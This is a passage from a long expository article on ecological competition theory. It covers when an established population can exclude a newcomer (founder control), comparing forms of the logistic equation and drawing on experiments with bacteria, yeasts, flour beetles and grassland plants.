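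Disasters that strike both populations can also push the ratio of growth rates outside the window for founder control. Ferragu and colleagues add random catastrophes to Verhulst's form and prove that the same conditions hold once each growth rate is replaced by an average that includes the losses. Suppose r1 is 1, r2 is 1.4, and a disaster kills half of each population about once every three years. That takes 0.23 off both averages, leaving 0.77 and 1.17. Their ratio is 1.52, so founder control is lost even though the disasters kill the same share of both populations. Ferragu and colleagues also construct a case that starts from dominance, in which the slower-growing type would exclude the faster-growing one if there were no catastrophes. Frequent catastrophes reverse that outcome, even though each one kills a larger share of the faster-growing type.

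### Mallet's objection to K

The two forms are the same equations in different notation. Replacing r1/a11 with K1, a21/a22 with α21, and so on turns one into the other, and for fixed values they give identical forecasts. They differ only when we ask what would happen if a population grew faster, because each form makes it natural to hold different quantities constant.

Mallet argues that the K form has misled generations of biologists on this point. In that form, growth per head is r(1 − N/K), so adding 0.1 to r adds 0.1 × (1 − N/K) to growth per head. The increase is nearly 0.1 when N is close to zero, 0.05 when N is half of K, and zero when N equals K. In Verhulst's form, the same change adds 0.1 at any density. A trait that helps in both crowded and empty conditions, such as better resistance to cold, is therefore easy to express in Verhulst's form but awkward to express in the K form.

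Mallet encountered the problem in Ecuador while studying two closely related butterflies, *Heliconius himera* and *Heliconius erato*. *H. himera* lives in dry forest higher up and *H. erato* in wet lowland forest, and they meet in a strip about 5 km wide. They are nearly the same size and prefer the same host plants, which grow throughout the strip and limit the butterflies' numbers. Mallet had assumed that each species had the higher growth rate on its own side.

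The textbook equations rule out that explanation because growth rates don't affect which outcomes are stable. With equal carrying capacities and competition coefficients near 1, they predict that neither species would have an advantage anywhere, or that the two would coexist across a broad zone if they had specialised a little on different resources. Mallet calls this the competition paradox, and other biologists had also encountered it. John Maynard Smith, a leading evolutionary theorist, judged it "an unfortunate feature of the logistic" and built a different model.

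In Verhulst's form the paradox goes away. If all four crowding terms are equal, subtracting one species' growth per head from the other's cancels them and leaves only r1 − r2. The species with the higher r gains on the other at every density until it has replaced it. The range of growth-rate ratios that allows founder control shrinks to the single value 1, so even a slight change in growth rates from the dry side to the wet side would change the winner.

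Mallet attributes the K form's popularity partly to convenience. Raymond Pearl promoted it in a 1930 textbook of medical statistics, where it suited a two-step method of fitting curves, which first finds the level at which the population settles and then estimates r. Gause's teacher Alpatov had worked with Pearl in the United States, and Gause took up the method in Moscow. After the war, most biologists learned the theory of competition from Gause. Eugene Odum's 1953 textbook named K the "carrying capacity".

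Treating K as a fixed fact about the environment also produces absurd results. If r is negative and the population is above K, the formula multiplies two negative numbers, so a population that should be dying out grows to infinity. The statistician Edwin Wilson used this in 1925 to mock Pearl, whose equation implied an infinite number of Canadians by 2012 when fitted to Canadian figures. In Verhulst's form, a population with negative r declines.

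Arditi, Bersier and Rohr (2016), in *The perfect mixing paradox and the logistic equation*, found another oddity by joining two patches of habitat. Suppose one wood settles at 100 squirrels and another at 300, with the same r, and the squirrels then move between them so freely that both always hold equal numbers. The K form predicts a total of 300, down from 400 when the woods were separate. With 150 squirrels in each, the poor wood holds 50% more than it can sustain and the rich one holds half of what it can, so losses in one cancel gains in the other. This drop is strange if K is read as the size of the habitat, because joining the woods doesn't make them smaller.

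Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that Verhulst's form gives the same total. They value it because its two parameters can each be averaged separately over the two woods, as long as abundance is measured as a density. They recommend it for general use and ask anyone who keeps the K form to allow for the fact that K tends to rise with r.

### The case for keeping K separate

Experiments can test whether K rises with r. Mallet cites work on three species of rice-feeding leafhopper, reared at different temperatures. On logarithmic scales, K rose with r at a slope of 0.935, where 1 would mean exact proportion. A review of 128 studies of water pollution found a similar slope, 0.94, between the fall in r and the fall in K as poisons were added. These results fit Verhulst's form well, but most of the variation comes from changing the surroundings of the same kind of animal, whereas a contest between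 an incumbent and a newcomer compares two kinds of organism in the same surroundings.

The evidence for that comparison is mixed. Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Environment-dependent pleiotropic effects of mutations on the maximum growth rate r*, analysed the growth curves of more than 7,000 genetically different yeasts in nine growth media. Faster-growing yeasts tended to reach higher numbers in three of the media and lower numbers in the other six. The correlation ranged from −0.52 to 0.53 and was lowest in the media where yeast grew best.

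Wei and Zhang explain the pattern by two opposing effects of faster growth on the final number of cells. A cell that makes energy faster gets less of it from each unit of food, but a cell that divides sooner uses less energy staying alive in the meantime. In a poor medium, where all the yeasts divide slowly, the second effect is larger, so faster-growing yeasts reach higher numbers. In a rich medium the first effect is larger, and they reach lower numbers. An earlier comparison of yeast strains, *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2008), found no correlation between growth rate and carrying capacity within a medium. Strains with larger cells reached lower numbers, however fast they grew.

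Neither form is right for every population. Mallet's comparisons of microbial strains mostly show r and K rising together, but the yeast results rule out a general law. The yeast results also settle only half of the question, because a yeast's carrying capacity when grown alone doesn't show how much a rival harms it.

A separate carrying capacity, K, is easiest to justify when the population cannot change the supply of the resource that limits it. Bowers, White and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary branching/speciation*, prefer to let K emerge from growth and crowding, but they accept a fixed K where something outside the population, such as the amount of space, rigidly limits it. The geneticists James Crow and Motoo Kimura had gone further in 1970, judging Verhulst's form a weak kind of population control that was probably unusual in nature.

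Even fixed space doesn't quite produce a fixed K, as Mallet shows with birds that need nest boxes. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes, each for one female. Adults die at a rate of 0.5 a year, and each young bird tries one box at random and dies if it is occupied. If each female produces one daughter a year, the population settles at 500, because half the boxes must be empty for births to balance deaths. With two daughters it settles at 750, and with ten at 950. From the first case to the last, r rises nineteenfold, from 0.5 to 9.5, but the population doesn't quite double. Faster breeding fills empty boxes sooner but doesn't increase the number of boxes. K therefore rises with r at low birth rates, somewhat as Verhulst's form predicts, but is practically fixed at high ones.

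Growth rate can also decide the winner with K fixed, if something other than crowding kills members of both populations. If members of each of the equal rivals in the K form are removed at a rate of 0.5 a year, the incumbents settle at 500. They then crowd the newcomers as much as 750 newcomers would, which leaves a quarter of K free. A rare newcomer therefore grows at 0.25 r2 − 0.5. It still dies out if r2 = 1, but if r2 = 3 it increases and wins from any starting numbers.

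Microbiologists have produced this reversal in the laboratory by growing mixed cultures and moving a small part of each into fresh medium every day. More cells are lost when the part moved is smaller. In *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment* (2020), the slow-growing bacterium *Pseudomonas veronii* excluded the faster *Pseudomonas putida* when a tenth of the culture survived each transfer, but *P. putida* won when only one part in 10,000 survived. Both results held whatever the starting proportions, so these were cases of dominance. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* (2019) reports that the same slow species lost to another fast one at a dilution the slow species could have survived alone. The two species coexisted at intermediate dilutions.

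### What to ask about a faster newcomer

In both forms, the incumbents shut out a newcomer if they can keep their own numbers above the level that just stops the newcomer from increasing when it is rare. That level is r2/a21 in Verhulst's letters and K2/α21 in the K form.

For the equal rivals, 667 incumbents are enough to stop the newcomer, and there are 1,000. If the harm from each incumbent rises in proportion to the newcomer's growth rate, r2, the number needed stays at 667 however fast the newcomer grows. If the harm from each incumbent stays the same, the number needed rises with r2 and passes 1,000 when r2 passes 1.5. The nest boxes are an intermediate case, because faster breeding raises the number of occupied boxes needed to stop a newcomer, but never above the total number of boxes.

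Whether faster copying helps a newcomer, be it a bird or a program, therefore depends on what happens to the extra copies when the place is already full. They may die or displace one another as fast as they appear, in which case faster copying only speeds up turnover. Or faster copying may increase additions more than losses at every density, including the density at which the incumbents live. Among 1,000 incumbents, doubling r2 from 1 to 2 changes the newcomer's growth per head from −0.5 to −1 in the first case, and from −0.5 to +0.5 in the second.

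## What makes rivals harm each other more than themselves?

Founder control requires each rival to harm the other more than itself, which is unusual. Two red squirrels eat the same food and nest in the same trees, while a grey squirrel shares only some of those resources with them. An extra red should therefore crowd the reds more than an extra grey does. If the two species lived in exactly the same way, a grey would crowd the reds as much as a red would, and α12 would be 1. Sharing resources alone can raise both competition coefficients to 1, but not both above 1.

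Eating more isn't enough to make rivals harm each other more than themselves, because two species that differ only in how much they eat have reciprocal competition coefficients, as in Volterra's model. Some other mechanism has to make the harm fall mainly on the other population.

*Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) reviews what bistable systems have in common. All of them contain a positive feedback loop, a chain of effects that amplifies the change that started it. The loop can consist entirely of harm. More reds mean fewer greys, which means less harm to the reds, so the reds increase further. Every pair of competitors has this loop, including pairs that coexist. Founder control also requires the loop to be stronger than the crowding within each population, which is the condition α12α21 > 1.

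### Poisons that spare the producer

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make colicins, proteins that kill other *E. coli*. Frank (1994) explains in *Spatial polymorphism of bacteriocins and other allelopathic traits* that the producers carry a piece of DNA with genes for both the toxin and immunity to it. The immunity neutralises the toxin once it is inside the cell, so the toxin kills strains without that DNA but not the producer's own.

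In *Structured habitats and the evolution of anti-competitor toxins in bacteria*, Chao and Levin (1981) grew toxin-producing bacteria together with sensitive bacteria in two habitats. In liquid, the producers had the advantage only if they made up more than about one cell in fifty. In soft agar, a jelly that holds the cells in place, they had the advantage even when they started as one cell in a million.

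Chao and Levin attribute the difference to who gets the food freed by killing. In liquid, the cells and the food are mixed, so a surviving sensitive cell gains as much from each death as a producer does. The producers also grow more slowly than the sensitive strain, and when they are scarce, they kill too few rivals to make up for that. In agar, each cell grows into a colony of its descendants. Toxin from a producer colony kills the sensitive bacteria nearby, and the colony gets the food in the cleared ring around it.

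Frank put the well-mixed contest into Lotka–Volterra form, with the same carrying capacity for both strains. Making the toxin cuts the producers' growth rate by a fraction a. The rate at which a full population of producers kills sensitive cells is g, measured against the sensitive strain's maximum growth rate. With the producers as population 1, Frank's equations give these competition coefficients:

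α12 = 1/(1 − a) and α21 = 1 − a + g

A sensitive cell doesn't poison other cells, but it uses more food than a producer, which uses only 1 − a as much, so each sensitive cell counts as more than one producer. A producer takes less food from the sensitive strain than another sensitive cell would, but it also kills sensitive cells. Because the carrying capacities are equal, founder control requires both coefficients to exceed 1, so a must be above zero and g must be above a.

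With a = 0.2 and g = 1, one of the cases Frank plots, the coefficients are 1.25 and 1.8. Measured against the sensitive strain's maximum growth rate, a few producers in a full population of sensitive cells shrink at a rate of 0.2, and a few sensitive cells among producers shrink at 0.8. Subtracting the sensitive strain's growth per head from the producers' leaves

gP − a

where P is the number of producers as a fraction of the carrying capacity. The producers gain on their rivals only while P is above a/g, which is a fifth in this case. If the cost is small and the culture is full, a threshold like Chao and Levin's 2% would mean that g is about fifty times a.

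Habitat quality changes the result because g rises in proportion to the carrying capacity. When more producers share the same volume, they encounter each sensitive cell more often. If a poorer medium holds a tenth as many bacteria, g falls from 1 to 0.1, which is below the cost of 0.2, and the sensitive strain wins from any starting numbers. Frank also models toxins that drift through the habitat and take time to break down. Toxin present at the start then lowers the number of producers needed to win, so a population can benefit from toxin it released earlier as well as from its present numbers.

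The 2% threshold also depends on how fast the producer makes toxin and on whether its rival makes one too. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* (Ghazaryan, Giladi and Gillor, 2019) compared strains that make colicin at different rates, again in liquid. A weak producer suppressed sensitive bacteria only when its starting share was above 2%, while a strain that made toxin about six times as fast did so from 0.5%. Against a rival that made its own colicin, the thresholds rose to about 10% for the weak producer and 1% for the faster one. These figures are based on survival after four hours, so they are better evidence of killing than of which strain would eventually win. In a separate 24-hour test that began with about one producer per hundred sensitive cells, even the weak producer outgrew the sensitive strain.

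The contrast between liquid and agar also appears in a model from *Allelopathy in Spatially Distributed Populations* (Richard Durrett and Simon Levin, 1997; a different Levin from Chao's co-author). Producers have a birth rate of 3, sensitive bacteria have a birth rate of 4, and both have a death rate of 1. The toxin raises the sensitive strain's death rate by 3 times the density of producers. If the bacteria mix evenly, producers alone fill 2/3 of the available space and sensitive bacteria alone fill 3/4. A few producers among the sensitive strain then have a growth rate of 3 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/4 per head, and a few sensitive bacteria among producers have a growth rate of 4 × 1/3 − 1 − 3 × 2/3 = −5/3. Because each strain shrinks when it is rare, the starting numbers decide which one wins.

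Durrett and Levin then simulated the same bacteria on a grid of 10,000 squares, where each affects only its four nearest neighbours. They started with producers on 1% of the squares and sensitive bacteria on half. The producers formed clumps that spread until they took over the grid. When Durrett and Levin cut the toxin's strength from 3 to 1, the sensitive strain won instead, even when it started at a low density. Both strengths give founder control when the bacteria are evenly mixed, but on the grid each strength has a single winner, so being established first no longer protects the loser. Durrett and Levin could not prove this mathematically, but their simulations agree with what Chao and Levin saw in agar.

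### Harm in one direction only

A toxin alone doesn't produce founder control. If making it doesn't slow the producers' growth, a is zero and the difference in growth per head is gP, which is positive whenever there are any producers. The producers then win from any starting numbers, though slowly at first if they are rare. If a exceeds the killing rate, the sensitive strain wins from any starting numbers. The starting mixture matters only between these cases, when making the toxin slows the producers' growth, but by less than the killing rate.

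The same holds for other kinds of harm. If α12 for the two equal rivals falls from 1.5 to 0.5 while α21 stays at 1.5, population 1 does heavy damage to population 2 and suffers little in return. Population 2 still shrinks when it is rare, but a few members of population 1 among 1,000 of population 2 now grow at +0.5 per head. This is dominance, and being there first only delays population 2's loss.

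Increasing the larger harm doesn't change this. If α21 rises from 1.5 to 100, population 1 still grows at +0.5 when it is rare, because that rate depends only on what population 2 does to it. An incumbent keeps a newcomer out through the harm it does to the newcomer. The two harms can be different kinds, though. In liquid, the toxin producers keep sensitive bacteria out by killing them, while the sensitive bacteria keep producers out by growing faster on the same food.

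### Changing the surroundings

A population can also harm its rival by making their shared environment less suitable for it. Many microbes, for example, change the acidity of their surroundings as they feed. In *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, Ratzke and Gore (2018) grew 119 soil bacteria on a medium rich in glucose and urea, and nearly all of them made the medium more acidic or more alkaline.

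Founder control appeared in a pair of bacteria that prefer opposite levels of acidity. *Lactobacillus plantarum* turns sugar into lactic acid and grows best in acid conditions. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* splits urea into ammonia, which makes the medium alkaline, as it prefers. So each species improves the medium for itself and spoils it for the other. Ratzke and Gore grew the two together, moving a hundredth of the culture into fresh medium every day, and the species that started out more abundant drove the other extinct. When they left out the glucose and urea, neither species could shift the acidity, and both persisted. The case is unusually strong because removing the proposed cause also removed the effect.

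Changing the surroundings isn't enough if the change harms the species that makes it. *Pseudomonas veronii* prefers acid conditions but makes its medium alkaline, and under some conditions it wipes itself out. *Serratia marcescens* acidifies the medium but tolerates alkaline conditions better. In a suitably buffered medium, where acidity changes more slowly, *S. marcescens* kept *P. veronii* alive because each species undid the other's harmful change to the medium.

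In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a few individuals in an empty place always increase. But *C. ammoniagenes* on its own died out in an unfavourable medium if it started below a minimum density, because too few cells could not make the medium alkaline enough to live in. This is a strong Allee effect, in which members of a population help one another, so the population grows above some minimum number and shrinks below it. A late arrival in such a culture has to overcome both the incumbent's harm and its own small numbers.

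### Diseases that one side tolerates

A population can also harm its rival through an enemy they share, such as a disease. If the incumbents tolerate the disease well, they can keep it circulating without losing many of their own members. Newcomers who tolerate it less well catch it from them, and catch it more often where there are more incumbents. In the equations, the disease then acts much like a poison, increasing the harm each incumbent does to the newcomers.

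In Britain, grey squirrels usually survive squirrelpox and red squirrels usually die of it. Only the greys harm their rivals this way, so the disease by itself favours them wherever the two species meet. Disease can produce founder control only if the less tolerant population can also keep the other out, for example through a second disease or better use of food.

*Emergence of microbial host dormancy during a persistent virus epidemic* (2025) shows that a single virus can produce founder control when the hosts also differ in other ways. It models two types of microbe that share a virus, and one type can go dormant to escape infection. For some parameter values, neither type can invade the other. In part of that range, each type can persist with the virus when the other type is absent. The model leaves open the shape of the separatrix, the boundary between starting conditions that lead to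 different outcomes, so it gives no figure for how large an invading group would have to be. The evidence for this mechanism is theoretical, whereas for toxins and acidity, researchers have changed the starting numbers in experiments and got a different winner.

### Eating what the rival needs

Two populations can produce founder control without poison or disease if each mainly uses up the resource the other is short of. Suppose there are two foods, and each species benefits more from a different one. The two can coexist if each mostly eats the food it benefits from more, because it then leaves its own kind short. But if each mostly eats the food its rival benefits from more, it leaves the rival short, so the species established first can keep the other out.

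Ke and Letten give figures for this using the ecologist David Tilman's resource model. In their example, each species gets twice as much from a unit of its favourite food as from a unit of the other food. When each eats its favourite twice as fast as the other food, their formulas show that a rival does 0.8 times as much harm as a member of the same species. In a second case, each species eats 3.552 units of its rival's favourite for every 2.718 units of its own. A rival then does 1.09 times as much harm as a member of the same species, just enough to make founder control possible.

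With a coefficient so close to 1, the two species also have to be well matched. Ke and Letten's formulas give founder control when the supplies of the two foods are 0.248 and 0.245. If the supplies rise to 0.30 and 0.38, the species that benefits more from the second food wins whatever the starting numbers, although neither species has changed its diet.

Pond plants are one example. Duckweed floats on the surface, where it gets plenty of light but has to take its nitrogen from the water. Waterweed grows below the surface and can draw nutrients from the mud, but it needs light from above. A thick cover of duckweed blocks that light, and a dense bed of waterweed takes the nitrogen that duckweed needs.

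In *Floating plant dominance as a stable state* (2003), Scheffer, Szabó and colleagues tested duckweed and waterweed together in 8-litre tanks with identical light and nutrients. They started two tanks with each of four mixtures of the plants. After 57 days the tanks had moved towards different final states, depending on how much of each plant they started with. Duckweed was more likely to win at higher nutrient levels, as one would expect if waterweed keeps it out by keeping nitrogen low.

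In the model that Scheffer and colleagues built alongside the experiment, a gram of waterweed lowers the nitrogen in the water fifteen times as strongly as a gram of duckweed. Duckweed shades waterweed twice as strongly as waterweed shades itself. If waterweed affects nitrogen no more than duckweed does, the model no longer has two alternative outcomes. So the plants have to differ in how strongly they lower nitrogen, as well as in where they grow.

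### Is the model about competition or aggression?

Garvey and Fowler (2024), in *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, object to calling any of this competition. In their model, which allows any number of populations and resources, populations harm one another only by eating shared resources. They found that the state in which all the populations coexist is always stable. In their view, competitors for food "might starve, but they do not fight", whereas the classical equations describe "antagonism, aggression and warfare".

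Their result follows largely from one assumption. Each population in their model has growth per head of

r(1 − N/K)

where K rises and falls with the amount of food left. Suppose incumbents eat so much that a newcomer's K drops from 1,000 to 10. Two newcomers still grow at r × (1 − 2/10), or 0.8r. However little food remains, a small enough group grows at nearly its maximum rate, so no incumbent can ever keep a newcomer out. This rules out dominance as well as founder control. It even rules out Volterra's result for two species sharing one food.

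In most resource models, a small population can also die out from a lack of nutrients. *Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities* (Dubinkina, Fridman and colleagues, 2019) models microbes that need both carbon and nitrogen and whose growth rate depends on whichever is in shorter supply. A steady flow also washes cells out of the vessel. Suppose a newcomer needs a nitrogen concentration of 2 to replace the cells it loses, and the incumbents hold nitrogen at 1. The newcomer then grows only half as fast as the flow removes it, so it dies out however few cells it has.

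This assumption makes exclusion possible, but founder control in the model also requires species to use carbon and nitrogen in different ratios. If all the species use the same ratio, Dubinkina and colleagues find only one stable community for each supply of nutrients. If the ratios differ, there can be several, and which one persists can depend on which species were already present. Different ratios don't guarantee several stable communities. In a version with four species, about half of the combinations of ratios they tried never gave more than one. In a version with 36 species, alternative stable communities were most common when carbon and nitrogen arrived in balanced amounts, and even then they appeared for only about 15% of supply rates.

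Dubinkina and colleagues also explain why many other resource models lack alternative outcomes. The usual versions of ecologist Robert MacArthur's model assume that every species grows by the same amount from a unit of a given nutrient. If yields differed between species, these models should also allow several stable outcomes. Garvey and Fowler acknowledge that some resource models reduce to the classical equations when the resource settles quickly.

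Their objection is still a good reason not to read the equations as a description of hungry animals with similar diets. Such animals would rarely meet the conditions for founder control, and we can't tell from a large competition coefficient whether the cause is a toxin, a disease or a shortage. But rivals can harm each other without aggression. Duckweed floats above waterweed and shades it out, while waterweed excludes duckweed by taking up nutrients from the water.

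## How often is founder control found in living communities?

The most direct tests for founder control come from microbes, where it is common. Experiments on soil bacteria and on nectar yeasts each found it in 41% of cases. It seems much rarer among land plants. In a broad survey of measured competition, at most 23% of plant pairs could have had it. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different tests on species that ecologists chose for different reasons.

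### The mutual-invasion test

Showing founder control requires two trials, which ecologists call a mutual-invasion test. In one, species 1 grows alone to its carrying capacity before a few members of species 2 arrive. In the other, the species swap roles. If the newcomers dwindle in both trials under the same conditions, neither species can increase when rare.

The conditions have to match, because otherwise a difference between them may have determined the winner. If one grass keeps another out in wet years but loses to it in dry ones, rainfall determines which one wins, whatever their starting numbers.

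Experimenters can also miss founder control by adding newcomers too early. Newcomers facing one of the two equal rivals, for example, can increase while there are fewer than 667 incumbents. Adding newcomers too late can make founder control appear where there is none, because the incumbents in a closed dish may have eaten all the food, and then no newcomer could grow, not even one of the incumbents' own species. In their work on nectar yeasts, Grainger and colleagues guarded against this by topping up the amino acids. In a separate trial, they added large extra doses, which reversed only a few cases of founder control.

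Two failed invasions still don't quite prove founder control, because a species with a strong Allee effect shrinks when it is rare, even without a rival. Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026), in *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, note that such species may fail to invade but still coexist stably once they are all abundant. To check for this, an experimenter can put the same small number of newcomers into an empty habitat. If they increase there but decline among the incumbents, the incumbents are keeping them out.

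### Why a win for the first arrival isn't enough

Many experiments on arrival order don't include this test. The experimenter adds one species, then the other, repeats the trial in the opposite order and compares the results. Zou and Rudolf collected 268 experiments on priority effects. Of the 257 whose lengths they could compare, 42% lasted no more than one generation of the organisms.

Three years can be too short to tell founder control from a slow defeat. Suppose α12 for the two equal rivals is 0.5 instead of 1.5, so that population 1 wins from any starting numbers. If ten of its members arrive among 1,000 of population 2, it still has only about 45 members after three years, while population 2 has more than 900. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly record a win for the first arrival. Measuring the rare population's growth rate would have shown from the start that it could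 invade.

The first species to arrive can also win permanently through a trait-dependent priority effect, in which early individuals harm their competitors more than late ones do. Zou and Rudolf contrast this with frequency-dependent priority effects, in which the early species benefits only from being more numerous. Founder control in the Lotka–Volterra sense is always frequency-dependent.

Experiments on microbes and zooplankton are the most likely to show frequency-dependent effects, because the early species can multiply for several generations before the other arrives. Experiments on plants, fish and amphibians mostly can't show them, because the gap between arrivals is usually shorter than a generation and many experimenters add equal numbers of early and late individuals. The early species then has no lead in numbers, so any advantage it has must come from something else.

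Both kinds can occur in one flower. Bacteria that reach the nectar first make it more acidic, which hinders yeasts that arrive later. Zou and Rudolf count this as trait-dependent, because arriving late lowers the yeasts' growth. Over a longer period the acidity also helps the bacteria multiply, so the outcome begins to depend on numbers as well.

Establishing first and emerging earlier each year can favour opposite sides. Zou and Rudolf modelled two species with a yearly life cycle that compete for the same food, where whichever emerges earlier in the year feeds faster. A species established several years before its rival could still lose if it emerged later each year.

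Simple arrival experiments can also miss founder control. An early species keeps its rival out only if it has had time to become numerous enough, so if the head start is short, the same species may win whichever arrives first. Of the 222 experiments in Zou and Rudolf's collection that controlled arrival times, only 58 used a graded range of head starts.

### Soil bacteria

In *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria*, Wright and Vetsigian (2016) ran mutual-invasion tests among 18 strains of soil bacteria. Nearly all belonged to *Streptomyces*, a genus that makes many antibiotics, and 13 came from one soil sample in Wisconsin.

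For each contest, they mixed about 100 spores of the newcomer with a full population of the incumbent in a thin layer of agar. The newcomer usually made up less than 0.1% of the mixture. After 12 days they collected the new spores and moved a fiftieth of them into fresh agar. They ran three such rounds and counted an invasion as successful if the newcomer then made up at least 1% of the community.

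The 18 strains make 153 pairs. In 63 of them, or 41%, neither strain could invade the other, so whichever was common at the start stayed common. In seven pairs, each strain could invade the other, and both were still present at the end. In the rest, just over half of all pairs, only one strain could invade the other. Six of the seven coexisting pairs included the same strain, a distant relative from another genus, so only one of the 136 pairs among the other 17 strains coexisted.

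Wright and Vetsigian then tried to rank the strains by competitive ability. Six tied for first place, and none of them could invade any of the other five. Growth rate accounted for about 17% of the variation in rank and final yield for less than 1%, and Wright and Vetsigian treat both as uncorrelated with rank.

The 1% threshold may have inflated the count a little. A newcomer that started at 0.1% and doubled its share every round would reach only 0.8% after three rounds and count as a failure. But slow invasions were probably uncommon, because most successful newcomers had almost replaced the incumbent within one or two rounds. The results were also repeatable, since only one of 32 repeated contests came out differently.

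Antibiotics explain part of the pattern. Strains very rarely lost their place to a strain they inhibited. But when Wright and Vetsigian compared pairs with similar gaps in rank, strains that inhibited their rivals were less likely to invade when rare. They suggest that making an antibiotic burdens a rare producer and brings it little benefit. This differs from Chao and Levin's result in soft agar, where toxin producers increased even from one cell in a million, so growing in agar doesn't always allow a rare producer to invade. Many of the pairs with founder control showed no visible inhibition, and the cause of founder control in those pairs is unknown.

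### Nectar yeasts

Grainger and colleagues worked with four yeasts from flower nectar, two of them strains of the same species. They tested all six pairs in six artificial nectars, which combined two levels of sugar with three of acidity. They dropped four of the 36 combinations of pair and nectar because one of the yeasts declined in that nectar even when alone.

In 13 of the remaining 32 combinations (41%), neither yeast could invade the other, and in the other 19 only one could. No pair coexisted in any nectar. The 41% happens to match the figure for soil bacteria, but it rests on only six pairs. Five of the six showed founder control in at least one nectar, so the outcome depended on the nectar as well as on the two yeasts.

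The yeasts had a strict order of competitive strength. A weaker yeast never invaded a stronger one in any nectar, but it sometimes kept the stronger one out. It did so more often in sugary nectar, which made the yeasts more evenly matched.

More than 90% of the combinations had a niche overlap above 1, meaning that on average the yeasts harmed each other more than themselves. Yet fewer than half had founder control. In the others, one yeast was so much stronger that it won even when it started rare. Strong mutual harm therefore protected the incumbent only when the two yeasts were similar in strength.

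Many of the pairs lay close to the boundary between founder control and dominance. The evidence was statistically clear for six of the 13 cases of founder control and eight of the 19 cases of dominance. The other 18 could have belonged on either side.

### Flour beetles and chance

Starting numbers can affect which species wins even when the competition coefficients favour coexistence. In *Initial abundance and stochasticity influence competitive outcome in communities* (2021), Dallas, Melbourne and colleagues set up 768 populations of two flour beetle species, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, whose adults eat eggs of both species. The populations began with 0 to 256 adults of each species. The experimenters let the adults lay eggs for 24 hours, discarded the adults, and counted the offspring five weeks later.

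The experiment lasted a single generation, so neither species had time to exclude the other. To find out which would win, Dallas and colleagues fitted a model to the counts and ran it 1,000 times from each starting mixture, for up to 1,000 generations. In these simulations, the starting mixture affected which species lasted longer, but from some mixtures the two species won about equally often.

The fitted coefficients rule out weak founder control, although this result resembles it. They give a niche overlap of about 0.74 and meet the condition for lasting coexistence, so both beetles would persist if births and deaths always followed the average. In the simulations, random events usually eliminated one of them anyway, and they can do so most easily while a species is scarce.

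*T. castaneum* won almost every time when the model included only chance in individual births and deaths, but the winner became much harder to predict when Dallas and colleagues added random variation in the surroundings, such as small differences in temperature or food. So if the more numerous species tends to win in an experiment, this may be because small populations are more likely to die out by chance, rather than because of founder control. Measuring each species' average growth when rare would distinguish between the two explanations.

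### Surveys of competition between plants

Ecologists have measured how strongly many plant species crowd their own members and how strongly they crowd other species. Adler, Smull and colleagues (2018) screened more than 5,400 publications for *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* and found 39 with usable measurements of both.

In about two-thirds of the comparisons, neighbours of both species harmed the plants. In these cases, competition within species was on average four to five times as strong as competition between them. In most of the remaining comparisons, the other species helped the plants while their own species harmed them, which favours coexistence even more.

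The surveyed papers gave all four crowding effects for 136 pairs, enough to calculate niche overlap. The overlap averaged 0.21 and was below 1 in 77% of pairs. Founder control is possible only in the other 23%, and some of those pairs are probably cases of dominance, as among the yeasts.

The overall average combines very different results. In experiments that varied the number of neighbours, niche overlap averaged 0.37, higher than in studies that only observed existing vegetation. A separate set of 97 pairs of Californian annual plants, also mentioned in the 2018 survey, averaged 0.85, which is close enough to 1 that some of those pairs may well exceed 1.

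Field observations may overestimate how strongly members of a species crowd each other. Tuck and colleagues (2018) suggest that competition pushes each species into the places where it competes best. Suppose one plant has taken over the damp hollows in a meadow and another the dry ridges. Most of the neighbours crowding a plant in a hollow now belong to its own species, so an ecologist measuring the meadow as it stands will find strong crowding within species and little between them. These measurements will underestimate how far the hollow plant would spread if someone removed its rival.

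Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022) compared 953 pairs of species, including phytoplankton, bacteria, yeasts and plants, in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*. They found that the rarer species had the advantage much more often than the more common one did. When the more common species had the advantage, the predicted result was mostly exclusion, which they list separately from priority effects. Pairs with predicted priority effects had a typical niche overlap of about 1.26.

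Their data also cast some doubt on a sharp contrast between microbes and plants. About 40% of the pairs had a niche overlap near 0 and about 40% had an overlap near 1, and the type of organism didn't explain which group a pair belonged to. When the overlap is near 1, a small measurement error can switch a pair's classification from coexistence to founder control or back.

Few ecologists have checked how large such errors are. Armitage (2024) re-examined a plant study that predicted how changes in rainfall would alter which species coexist. After Armitage accounted for the uncertainty in the measurements, most of the predicted changes had only weak support. In the 2026 review, Adler and colleagues found that only six of 64 studies that had fitted their own models of competition had tested them against independent data. Most published cases of founder control in plants are therefore predictions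 from fitted equations rather than observed exclusions.

### Grasslands invaded by annual plants

California's grasslands are a plausible place to find founder control among plants. Annual grasses from overseas have spread across them, and the native perennials have declined. *Understanding the emergence of contingent and deterministic exclusion in multispecies communities* (Song, Uricchio and colleagues, 2021) examines three of the invading annuals and two native perennials at Jasper Ridge, a reserve near San Francisco. Competition was generally stronger between these five species than within them, the reverse of the usual pattern in the 2018 survey.

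Exclusion takes too long to observe in a grassland, so Song and colleagues simulated it from field measurements of seed survival, germination and competition. They tried every possible order of arrival, adding each species only after the earlier arrivals had settled. If a species died out in some orders but not in others, it had lost because of when it arrived.

In communities of two species, arrival order determined whether 31% of the species survived, while 23% died out in every order. In communities of five, the figures were 9% and 85%. A larger community is more likely to contain at least one species strong enough to beat the others whenever it arrives. But arrival order still affected at least one species in a roughly constant share of communities.

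The native perennials were protected partly because adults survive from one year to the next. When Song and colleagues treated them as annuals in the model, arrival order decided fewer contests, and more often the same species won regardless of which arrived first. Adult survival raises the perennials' effective growth rate without changing the competition coefficients. This can be enough to let a weaker competitor that would otherwise always lose win if it establishes first.

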